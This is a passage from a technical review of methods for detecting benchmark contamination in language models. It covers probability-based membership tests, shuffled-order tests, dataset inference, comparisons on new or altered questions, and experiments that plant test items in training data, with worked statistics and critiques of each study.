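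For a small model, training twice on half as much data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Repetition therefore makes text easier to detect, so a widely copied benchmark question is easier to detect than a typical web page. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a passage and how easily they could get a model to reproduce it. A clean result on either a completion test or a probability test therefore doesn't make the other redundant.

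The 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition tried to set a fairer test using source code. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, took members from the public training data of StarCoder2, a family of code models, and non-members from a collection without near-copies of that data. They trained a word-based classifier to separate the two groups and kept only the files it got wrong. According to the competition's website, every method the organisers tried did worse on these files than on a random sample.

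| Method | AUC on StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|
| SERSEM (winner) | 0.773 |
| Min-K% | 0.597 |
| Loss | 0.594 |
| CalibratedProbs (other entry) | 0.591 |
| PAC (compares original and altered text) | 0.563 |

On Mellum, a model the entrants could not use during development, SERSEM scored 0.753 and the others between 0.568 and 0.613. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and odd formatting, and it also uses the model's internal activations. Its lead is large, but the members and non-members came from different collections, and the word-based filter may not have removed differences in commenting or formatting style. The report gives no result for a blind classifier using those features. Even if none of the lead comes from such differences, an AUC of 0.77 is too low to show whether a model was trained on a particular file.

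### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

A tester who only wants to know whether a model saw the benchmark as a whole can compare the probabilities the model gives to the same questions in different orders. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the published file may have learned which question follows which, and if so, it will give the file a higher probability in its original order than in others. Oren, Meister and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023).

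The tester joins the questions into one long text in the published order and records the log-probability the model gives it, then does the same for many random shuffles. The p-value has the same form as the one Cooper and colleagues use for single items, with shuffles in place of control questions. If the tester tries 99 shuffles of a set of ferry problems, and the model gives two of them at least as high a probability as the published order, then p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03.

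If the model was not trained on the file and the order is arbitrary, the published order is equivalent to another random shuffle and has a 3% chance of ranking in the top three. This holds however good the model is at predicting questions, because every shuffle contains the same questions. The test doesn't need a control set of unseen questions, so it avoids the problem that undermined WikiMIA.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot be lower than 0.01, so Oren and colleagues also developed a version that can combine many small preferences for the published order into very strong evidence. It divides the benchmark into segments. In each segment, the tester subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across segments is above zero. If 50 segments had an average difference of 2 and a standard deviation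 of 6, t would be 2/(6/√50) ≈ 2.36 and p about 0.01.

The test's power was measured on a model with 1.4 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens with copies of ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, but missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became fairly reliable at about four copies.

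Oren and colleagues then tested five existing models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. One exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001. That is at the edge of significance given that they ran nearly 40 tests. They compared these results with those from a model trained on known numbers of test-set copies, and concluded that the five models had probably not seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. The comparison is rough, because the five models differ in size from that model and several trained on far more text.

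The guarantee against false positives fails if the order isn't arbitrary. If a file's questions are numbered, sorted by difficulty or grouped with near-duplicates, a model could give the published order a higher probability without having been trained on it. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's subject files had this problem. It may also have affected *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to models with 7 billion weights and reported contamination by several multilingual benchmarks. One of them, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph, and any model is likely to give the text a higher probability when those questions stay together.

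Even when it is correct, a negative result from this test also rules out only one kind of exposure, which is training on the questions in their published order. As Braun points out, the test can't detect questions that entered the training data as paraphrases, in a different format or one at a time. The bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench reached training data through the projects' own pages, which don't follow the benchmark's order. Developers also commonly shuffle their fine-tuning examples, so a model could train on every question in a benchmark and still show no preference for the published order.

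### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference also tests a whole set of items, but it doesn't rely on their order. It works because a signal too weak to classify one item can become clear when averaged over many. Suppose training shifts an item's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The AUC for classifying single items would be about 0.53, hardly better than guessing. If a tester compares the average scores of 100 suspect items and 100 unseen ones, the expected shift gives p ≈ 0.24. With 1,000 items on each side, it gives p ≈ 0.01.

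The method that Maini and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Collect a suspect set and a reference set from the same source, with the reference set certainly unseen. Divide each into halves A and B.
2. Calculate 52 scores for every item, including the loss, Min-K% and comparisons with altered text.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear model that combines the scores to separate suspect items from reference items. This step is needed because the most useful score differs from one kind of text to another.
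4. Apply the combination to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect items look more like training data.

On Pythia models, the method detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile with p below 0.1, using 1,000 passages from each set. It gave no false positives when both sets came from data not used in training.

A suitable reference set is hard to find. Maini and colleagues had copyright disputes in mind, where an author might have unpublished drafts of the same book. Benchmarks rarely have a comparable set of unpublished questions. Another part of the same benchmark could serve instead, but if the model also trained on that part, the test will find no difference between the two sets. Pooling can also hide a small leak. If only a tenth of the suspect items in the example above had leaked, the average shift would be 0.01 standard deviations, and 1,000 items would be far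 too few to detect it. The size of a benchmark therefore limits how small a leak the method can find.

Post-hoc dataset inference is a way to create a reference set when the tester has none. The tester fine-tunes a small language model on some of the suspect text, then uses it to generate new endings for the rest. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the reference set. Real and generated text differ whether or not the suspect model was trained on the real text, so the tester trains one classifier on the text alone and another that also uses the suspect model's probabilities. If the second classifier separates the sets significantly better, the tester takes this as evidence that the model was trained on the suspect text.

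### Adding an example from the same benchmark

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, which needs no reference set. The test relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text better after reading similar ones. For example, an unfamiliar ferry problem is easier to predict after another ferry problem, which shows the format and the sort of numbers to expect. A model that has already trained on the whole set of problems learns little from the extra one, which may even disrupt what it has memorised.

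For each item x, the tester calculates

Δ(x) = log-probability per token of x after another item from the set − log-probability per token of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If an extra ferry problem lowers the model's confidence on 870 of 1,000 problems, the score is 87%. Testers treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as evidence against it.

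Zawalski and colleagues compared the CoDeC scores of datasets that various open models had trained on with those of datasets published later. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 99.9%, against 78.5% for Min-K%. This figure is for whole datasets, so it isn't comparable with the results for single passages. The seen datasets included parts of the Pile, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks and news, and this difference could have made them easier to separate. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that CoDeC responds to training, because scores rose above 90% for every dataset the researchers trained a model on.

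Fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions the model had not seen, so CoDeC detects familiarity with a type of question more than memory of particular items. This helps it find rewritten copies, which most other tests miss, but a high score can also come from training on similar material. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data.

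### Three methods tested on real benchmarks

Developers of these methods tested them mostly on large bodies of text and on models without much post-training. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested dataset inference, its post-hoc version and CoDeC on benchmark-sized datasets. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion weights, some of them post-trained. For 335 evaluations they knew whether the model had trained on the data, and the methods gave the right answer in 201 of them (60%).

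| Method | Pythia on parts of the Pile | OLMo 2 on three benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tested | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 | 71 of 144 |

Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the training and test portions are close to a random split. It missed only the general web text. It did worse on three OLMo 2 models, which had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on no part of MMLU or of DROP, a reading benchmark. Using each benchmark's test questions as the reference set, dataset inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three models, but it also wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions for all three. This is probably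 because the training and test questions of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style.

The same thing happened with PLLuM, a family of Polish models. Dataset inference flagged the data used for their preference training in all 11 versions tested, including five base models that had not yet gone through preference training, a late stage of post-training.

Dataset inference also missed many cases of training. It failed to detect that any of the seven medical models had trained on the training questions of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, though all of them had. The results in the paper's tables add up to 23 detections in the 48 cases where a model had trained on the data, and 14 false detections in the other 96. Of the 107 clean results, 25 were wrong. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 96 of the 144 cases, compared with 105 for dataset inference.

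Post-hoc dataset inference failed because benchmarks contain too little text. A generator fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages wrote endings so unlike the real ones that a classifier could tell them apart from the text alone, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90, so the suspect model's probabilities could add almost nothing. The method detected one of the 19 cases where a model had trained on the text. Most of its 25 correct answers were for cases where the model had not. On posts from the Hacker News forum, every answer was wrong: it flagged the unseen posts and cleared the ones the models had trained on. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the text in each part of the Pile, correct answers on the Pile rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

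CoDeC couldn't distinguish the parts of a dataset a model had trained on from the parts it hadn't. It flagged both the training and test portions of every part of the Pile, so half of those results were wrong. With OLMo 2, its scores on the GSM8K training questions fell from 86% to 56% to 17% as model size increased, although all three models had trained on them. For the middle model, it marked the training questions as unseen and flagged the test questions, which the model had not trained on. The totals count inconclusive scores, between 60% and 80%, as errors, which makes CoDeC look somewhat worse than excluding them would.

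Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings, so careful tuning might improve all three methods. They suggest using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset, and consider open records of training data the most reliable basis for claiming a benchmark is clean.

They also applied dataset inference and CoDeC to open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, whose training data isn't public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on the GSM8K training questions, and its CoDeC scores were lower than the others'. From this they infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on those questions. The inference is weak, because CoDeC gave the largest OLMo 2 model a score of only 17% on the same questions, even though that model had trained on them.

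### Answers learned through reinforcement learning

Most of these tests measure the probability a model gives to a question's text, but its benchmark score depends on the answer, which it can memorise without the question's wording. Measuring the probability of the answer instead doesn't help much, because a model that can work out the answer will also give it a high probability.

Reinforcement learning widens this gap because it rewards successful attempts without directly raising the probability of the benchmark's text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that tests based on the probability of a text, which can work for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, become unreliable for items used only in reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was exposed to ZebraLogic puzzles in this way.

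Later training can also hide a model's earlier exposure to benchmark questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports experiments with a Qwen2.5 model that had already been fine-tuned on benchmark questions. The longer the researchers then trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the worse the detection methods performed. RAFT, a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful answers, had no such effect. A developer could therefore unintentionally weaken the evidence of contamination through ordinary post-training.

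### What closed models permit

Every test described so far needs the probability of text that the tester supplies. Anyone can calculate this for an open-weight model, and developers can for their own models. Outsiders generally can't for the leading closed models, because the companies return either no token probabilities or only those for the model's own output. The ordering test, which Braun describes as the only option for a closed model, can be run on one only if the company returns probabilities for supplied text.

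Outsiders can still estimate probabilities by sampling. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) compares several methods, including SaMIA. This method gives a model the start of a text, collects many continuations and measures how many word sequences they share with the real ending. It is close to a completion test with repeated attempts, and it has the same weakness, because a model can guess some endings without having memorised them. It also can't detect a small rise in the probability of wording that never appears in the samples, though probability tests were meant to find such rises.

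## Comparing scores on old and new questions

Outsiders can rarely see the probabilities a closed model gives to a benchmark question, but anyone who can use the model can mark its answers. A tester can therefore compare its score on the benchmark with its score on equivalent questions it cannot have seen. If recall raised the benchmark score, the score on the new questions should be lower. This comparison can catch a model that, like the weaker ferry model, has memorised the answers but not the wording of the questions. A completion test would miss such a model.

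The difference between the two scores has two parts, apart from chance:

old score − new score = E + D

The gap between a model's score on the old questions and its score on the new ones is E + D. E is the score effect, and D is how much higher a model that had seen neither set would score on the old questions. D is positive if the old questions are easier. The tester wants to know E but can measure only the gap, so a gap of zero means no score effect only if D is also zero.

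### Commissioning a matching set

Researchers can keep D small by having people write new questions that follow the pattern of the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI had published in 2021, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. Because models do worse with large numbers, the researchers kept only 1,205 problems, whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, and called the set GSM1k.

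Three checks tested how closely GSM1k, the new question set, matched GSM8K, the old one. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's publication scored about the same on both sets, but they were so weak at arithmetic that this check could easily have missed a difference in difficulty.

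The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new questions (GSM1k) than on the old ones (GSM8k). With roughly 1,200 questions in each set and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the Mistral models did worse on the new questions. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

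The lack of a drop doesn't show that GSM8K was missing from those models' training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models may have trained on the problems but become good enough at arithmetic to solve new ones equally well. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that its developer is unlikely to have removed the problems from that model's training data alone.

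A drop in score on new questions doesn't prove that a model trained on the old ones. Models that gave the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, had almost no drop. A developer can also inflate a benchmark score without training on the test questions, by producing several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best on the benchmark.

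### Estimating the difference in difficulty

Commissioning questions is expensive, and questions that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for models. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, estimate D from the scores of other models instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Score a group of reference models on both the old and the new questions.
2. Fit a curve H that converts a score on the new questions into the expected score on the old ones. It assumes that a model's rank among the reference models should be about the same on both sets.
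3. Score the suspect model on both sets and calculate δ = old score − H(new score).
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models, to see how much δ varies by chance.

In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new questions. Judging by the reference models, it should then score 37% on the old ones, but it scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. The difference between the model's two scores is only 12 points because the old questions are much harder.

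To test ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned two small models on benchmark questions in many ways, which gave 61 usable models. ConStat detected contamination in 98% of these models when it used newly generated questions as the comparison, and its estimates of how much contamination had raised their scores were close to the true values (r² = 0.94). The one model it missed had gained about 5 points. All 61 models were contaminated, so the detection rate doesn't show how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean one.

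When the researchers compared scores on the old questions with scores on reworded versions, ConStat detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. For GSM8K, its estimate of the effect on scores was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. More than half of the gain therefore carried over to the reworded questions. Gains also carried over in Singh's experiments, so a tester who only rewords a benchmark will underestimate the effect.

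Dekoninck and colleagues then tested each of their 20 reference models against the others. They found five cases where a model scored 3 to 8 points too high, judging by its results on newly generated questions. These included Mistral 7B on GSM8K and Llama 3 70B on ARC, a set of science questions. Comparing two different benchmarks was less reliable. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its result on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. But the model had to choose an option immediately on MathQA, while it could write out its working on GSM8K, and the researchers suspect this explains much of the gap.

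The estimate is also only relative to the reference models. If all of them gained 5 points from having seen the old questions, the curve H includes those 5 points, and a suspect model with the same gain gets a δ of zero. This is a serious problem for a famous benchmark that every developer's data probably contains. The researchers reply, correctly, that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. However, those scores are not enough for deciding whether a model can do a particular task at all.

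### Altering existing questions

An easier approach is to change a detail in an old question so that it has a different answer. If the *Maren* leaves at 10:05 instead of 9:40, it arrives at 11:35. A model that still answers 11:10 has probably remembered the original. Giving the old answer is a more direct sign of recall than a lower score, because a harder question might also lower the score but wouldn't be expected to lead the model to that particular answer.

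Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three R1-Distill models for memorisation, using 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They took the problems that a model could answer without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each. In English, the models gave the old answer to 27–32% of the altered problems when they answered immediately, and to 16–25% when they reasoned first. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits because the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the altered problems.

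The same study reworded the problems without changing their answers. In English, the models then solved 70–86% without reasoning and nearly all of them with it. The researchers take this as evidence of real reasoning, but a model can also recall a memorised answer when the problem is reworded. The 70–86% figure is also hard to interpret, because a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts might fail it in the next ten even with the same wording.

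A model that never gives the original answer to an altered question may still be relying on memory. It may have memorised the steps for solving the original question, which also work with the new numbers.

### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

In April 2026 Anthropic used altered questions to judge a benchmark score it knew might be inflated. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 86.1% on CharXiv without tools, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had searched for exact copies of items with distinctive answers and found that Mythos Preview's training data still contained most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs.

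Staff then altered the question or chart in 100 items by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question about the second-highest series in a chart could become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorisation had a limited effect and that contamination probably did not contribute meaningfully to the score.

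The higher scores suggest that the altered items were easier, which could hide a gain from recall. The table uses invented figures to show how.

| | Original items | Altered items | Lead of altered items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without recall | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Model whose recall adds 4 points on the originals | 84% | 85% | 1 point |

The second model scores higher on the altered items even though recall has raised its score on the original items by 4 points. To rule out a case like this, Anthropic would need to know how much easier the altered items were. It could estimate the difference by giving both versions to people, as Zhang and colleagues did, or to a model that had certainly not trained on CharXiv.

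The set is also small. For two unrelated sets of 100 items, with an accuracy of about 86% on each, the 95% interval for the difference is

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ ±0.096,

or 9.6 points either way. But each altered item here has a matching original, and a confusing chart will often defeat the model in both versions. Comparing the items in pairs removes much of this shared variation. If the model gets b items right only in the altered version and c items right only in the original, out of n pairs, the difference is (b − c)/n and its interval is about

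±1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 6 and c = 5, the score is 1 point higher on the altered items, give or take 6.5. Pairing has narrowed the interval by a third, but the true difference could still be more than 5 points in favour of the originals. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence. If each were equally likely to do better on either version, all three would do better on the altered items one time in eight, and more often if they tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

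Some altered questions also use the same chart as the original. If a model has memorised what the chart shows, perhaps from the paper it came from, that could help the model answer both versions, and comparing the scores would not reveal the memorisation.

The test is much better evidence against a large effect from memorisation than against a small one. If recall explained all of Mythos Preview's 25-point lead over Opus 4.6, the altered items would have to be about 25 points easier than the originals for the model to score higher on them. Staff who were trying to match the difficulty are unlikely to have missed by that much, but it remains quite possible that recall added a few points.

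Anthropic could not run this test on MMMU-Pro. Many of the benchmark's images had entered the training data, mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents that reprint the same material. Only a few questions, such as those about charts, were easy to alter without changing their difficulty, and testing only those would have given a biased result. Anthropic had no good way to estimate how much this had affected the score, so it left the MMMU-Pro score out of the system card. A developer that had not searched its data would have had no reason to leave the score out, so a published score is not evidence that the benchmark was clean.

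### Questions written after the training cutoff

Annual competitions provide new questions that a model cannot have memorised if its training ended before the contest. MathArena, a project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models on new mathematics contests within hours or days. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared scores on AIME 2024, which was widely available online, with scores on AIME 2025. They used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years. For example, if the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60% one year and at least 50% the next, those two scores would count as equivalent.

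Many models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores predicted. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest, perhaps because fewer copies of its problems were in the training data.

The AIME has only 30 problems a year, however. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 33.3% on the 2025 problems, with a stated margin of 8.4 points. That margin was calculated as if the four attempts at each problem were independent. If the four attempts always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 17 points for one year and up to 25 for the difference between two years. Chance can't plausibly explain a 40-point gap, but it could explain a gap of 10 or 20 points in a single model. Similar gaps in many models are not independent confirmation, because the models all answered the same problems.

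Adjusting for human results also doesn't fully correct for difficulty, because models and people have different strengths. Across four contests in 2025, the models averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics, so a year with less combinatorics could raise their scores more than people's. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the completion tests provide separate evidence of recall on AIME 2024.

A new contest can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. The first AIME problem depends on finding the numbers b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which someone had already asked on Quora. They also found a discussion of counting sets with the same least common multiple, the subject of the AIME problem that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly despite faulty working. The researchers judged that most of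 the nine were easier problems and that the matches didn't affect the overall results. But if a model remembers the older versions, its score on the new contest is too high, and the comparison underestimates how much recall helped on the old one.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the USA Mathematical Olympiad of 21 and 22 March 2026, which took place after the model's training cutoff. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% over ten attempts at each of the six problems, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. Two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's own, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can solve hard problems it has not seen, but it doesn't show how much recall contributed to the model's scores on older benchmarks in other subjects.

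### Benchmarks with regular new editions

Questions from a new contest are new only until developers train their next models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that MathArena retired its competition benchmarks partly because of contamination and partly because models had become too good at them. MathArena now builds a benchmark called ArXivMath from recent research papers. A language model extracts questions from the papers, and a person checks them. MathArena normally publishes a new edition every month and retires each one after three months.

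Since August 2026 the project has favoured questions that were open until the source paper answered them. Such questions made up 25 of the 57 in the August edition. Favouring them reduces the problem of near-copies, because a website can't have published the answer to a question nobody had solved.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the latest three editions.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
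|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Kimi's score fell by 19 points between August and October, while the other four fell by about 4 on average. By ConStat's reasoning, harder questions would account for those 4 points, leaving 15 unexplained. With only about 50 questions in each edition, chance could produce a difference of almost 19 points either way. The fall would suggest contamination only if Kimi's training ended after the August papers appeared but before the October ones. The fall is a reason to look more closely at Kimi's answers, but it is not by itself evidence of recall.

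Dekoninck and colleagues report that models have almost always scored about the same on ArXivMath editions from before and after the models' release. This pattern across many models is good evidence that recall doesn't greatly inflate ArXivMath scores in general. It is weaker evidence about any one model, because at an accuracy of 80%, scores on two 50-question editions can differ by almost 16 points by chance.

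Comparing scores on old and new editions also can't reveal gains from practising a style of question. The MathArena team used its own methods to turn older papers into almost 6,000 training questions, then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a larger model's answers to them. The small model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models recognise false mathematical claims. Some of the gain may be real improvement, but a developer could train a model on a benchmark's format in this way and raise the model's scores on every future edition, leaving no gap between old and new questions.

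### Private test sets

Some benchmark authors keep their questions unpublished instead of replacing them. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM1k, promising to release it by June 2025. To test closed models, they still had to send the questions to the companies that run them and rely on those companies not to train on them. They also held back a few extra problems in case of a leak.

Private questions are also hard for outsiders to check for errors. Balunovic and colleagues object that the owners can give access to only some developers, and cite FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as a case where this happened. Testers also can't measure recall with a private set alone, because they need a public set of equal difficulty to compare it with. Comparisons with newer benchmarks require equal difficulty too. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for example, are larger than those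 in SWE-bench Verified, so a lower score on Pro doesn't show that a model memorised the older tasks.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination: direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired. It argues that a private test set prevents only the direct kind. Acquired contamination happens during the test, for instance if a model with web access looks up the answer. The answers to ArXivMath are all in public papers, so MathArena gives models software for calculations but no internet access.

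## Experiments that put test items into training on purpose

A comparison of old and new questions always leaves some doubt about whether the two sets were equally hard. Researchers can remove most of that doubt by choosing test items at random, adding them to a model's training data and keeping the others out. With enough items, random assignment makes the two groups about equally hard, so a clear gap in accuracy must come from training on the items. The researchers also know which test items the model was trained on, so they can check which ones a detection method misses.

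The version that needs the least compute compares seen and unseen items within one model, but it misses any gain that spreads to the unseen items. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR training raised accuracy equally on the seen and unseen halves, so comparing them would have shown no effect. Comparing the model with a second one trained without the items shows the whole effect, but takes another training run.

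Magar and Schwartz (2022) used the within-model version on BERT. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that adding test items with their answers to pre-training data raised scores significantly, but adding only the items' text did not. This suggests that the reading passages in GPT-3's training data, which appeared without their questions, had little effect on its scores.

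### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a benchmark of competition problems where the model has to write out a solution. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million weights, on web text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

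Adding up to ten copies of the test set to the training data made almost no difference to accuracy, but at around 100 copies, accuracy jumped close to its maximum. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of that model's training data, which is a very large amount of contamination.

The models had learned only to reproduce memorised answers. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

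Loss on the reference solutions responded much sooner than accuracy. For each number of copies, the researchers fitted the curve

L(C) = L∞ + k·C^(−a),

where C is the computation spent on training and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For clean training data, L∞ was 3.594. Almost every model that saw even one copy had a lower loss than that, so the researchers conclude that a single copy can be worth more than infinite computation on clean data. The conclusion depends on extrapolating a curve with three free parameters from five small models. It also concerns loss only, since one copy didn't help the models solve the problems.

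Recited solutions were easily disrupted by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it takes less probable ones more often. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of about 2 in lightly contaminated models and up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. A model that is reciting can make an error at any token. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-token solution is entirely correct 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time.

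In the trained models, the chance of error also changed along the solution. The loss at token t roughly followed u + A·t^(−α), where u is a part that never goes away and the rest shrinks as the model sees more of the text it memorised. The chance of reproducing T tokens is then about

P(T) ≈ exp[−u(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

If u is above zero, this chance falls exponentially with length. If u is practically zero and α is above 1, the model's confidence in each successive token rises so quickly that the chance levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), and the model can recite even a very long solution. Raising the temperature lowers the effective α, which can make a stable recitation break down.

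Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. It probably works much less well on a capable model, because one that remembers only the final answer, or one useful step, can work out the rest in different words each time. Some randomness in its wording would therefore do little harm.

### How contamination fades

Later training can erase much of what a model memorised. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in web text. They repeated different groups of questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times and left 10,000 questions out. They first removed near-duplicates, because in all seven benchmarks some questions give away the answers to others. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the amount recommended by the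 Chinchilla rule.

| Weights | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the 350-million-weight model's accuracy by 11 points, whereas ten copies of MATH barely helped a model of nearly the same size. The most likely reason is that these benchmarks only require the model to give the right option a higher probability than a few others, which takes much weaker memorisation than writing out a solution.

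The effect shrank as the researchers added more clean text. With 12 copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no measurable gain at 15 times that amount. In another experiment, all the copies appeared between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, even questions that had appeared 144 times showed no gain in accuracy. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, a small effect of the contamination remained.

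Bordt and colleagues then tried this on a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment. The effect of contamination also faded, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. "Forgotten" in these studies therefore means the remaining effect was too small for the experiment to detect.

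For models too expensive to retrain, Bordt and colleagues estimated forgetting from weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After n steps, the share of an earlier update that is still directly present in the weights is

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₙλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each step and λ sets the strength of the decay. In their experiments, models forgot items at least as fast as w fell. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had lost the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The estimate is rough, because an early update also influences every later one. It also gives no reassurance about items that Llama saw in the other 90% of its training.

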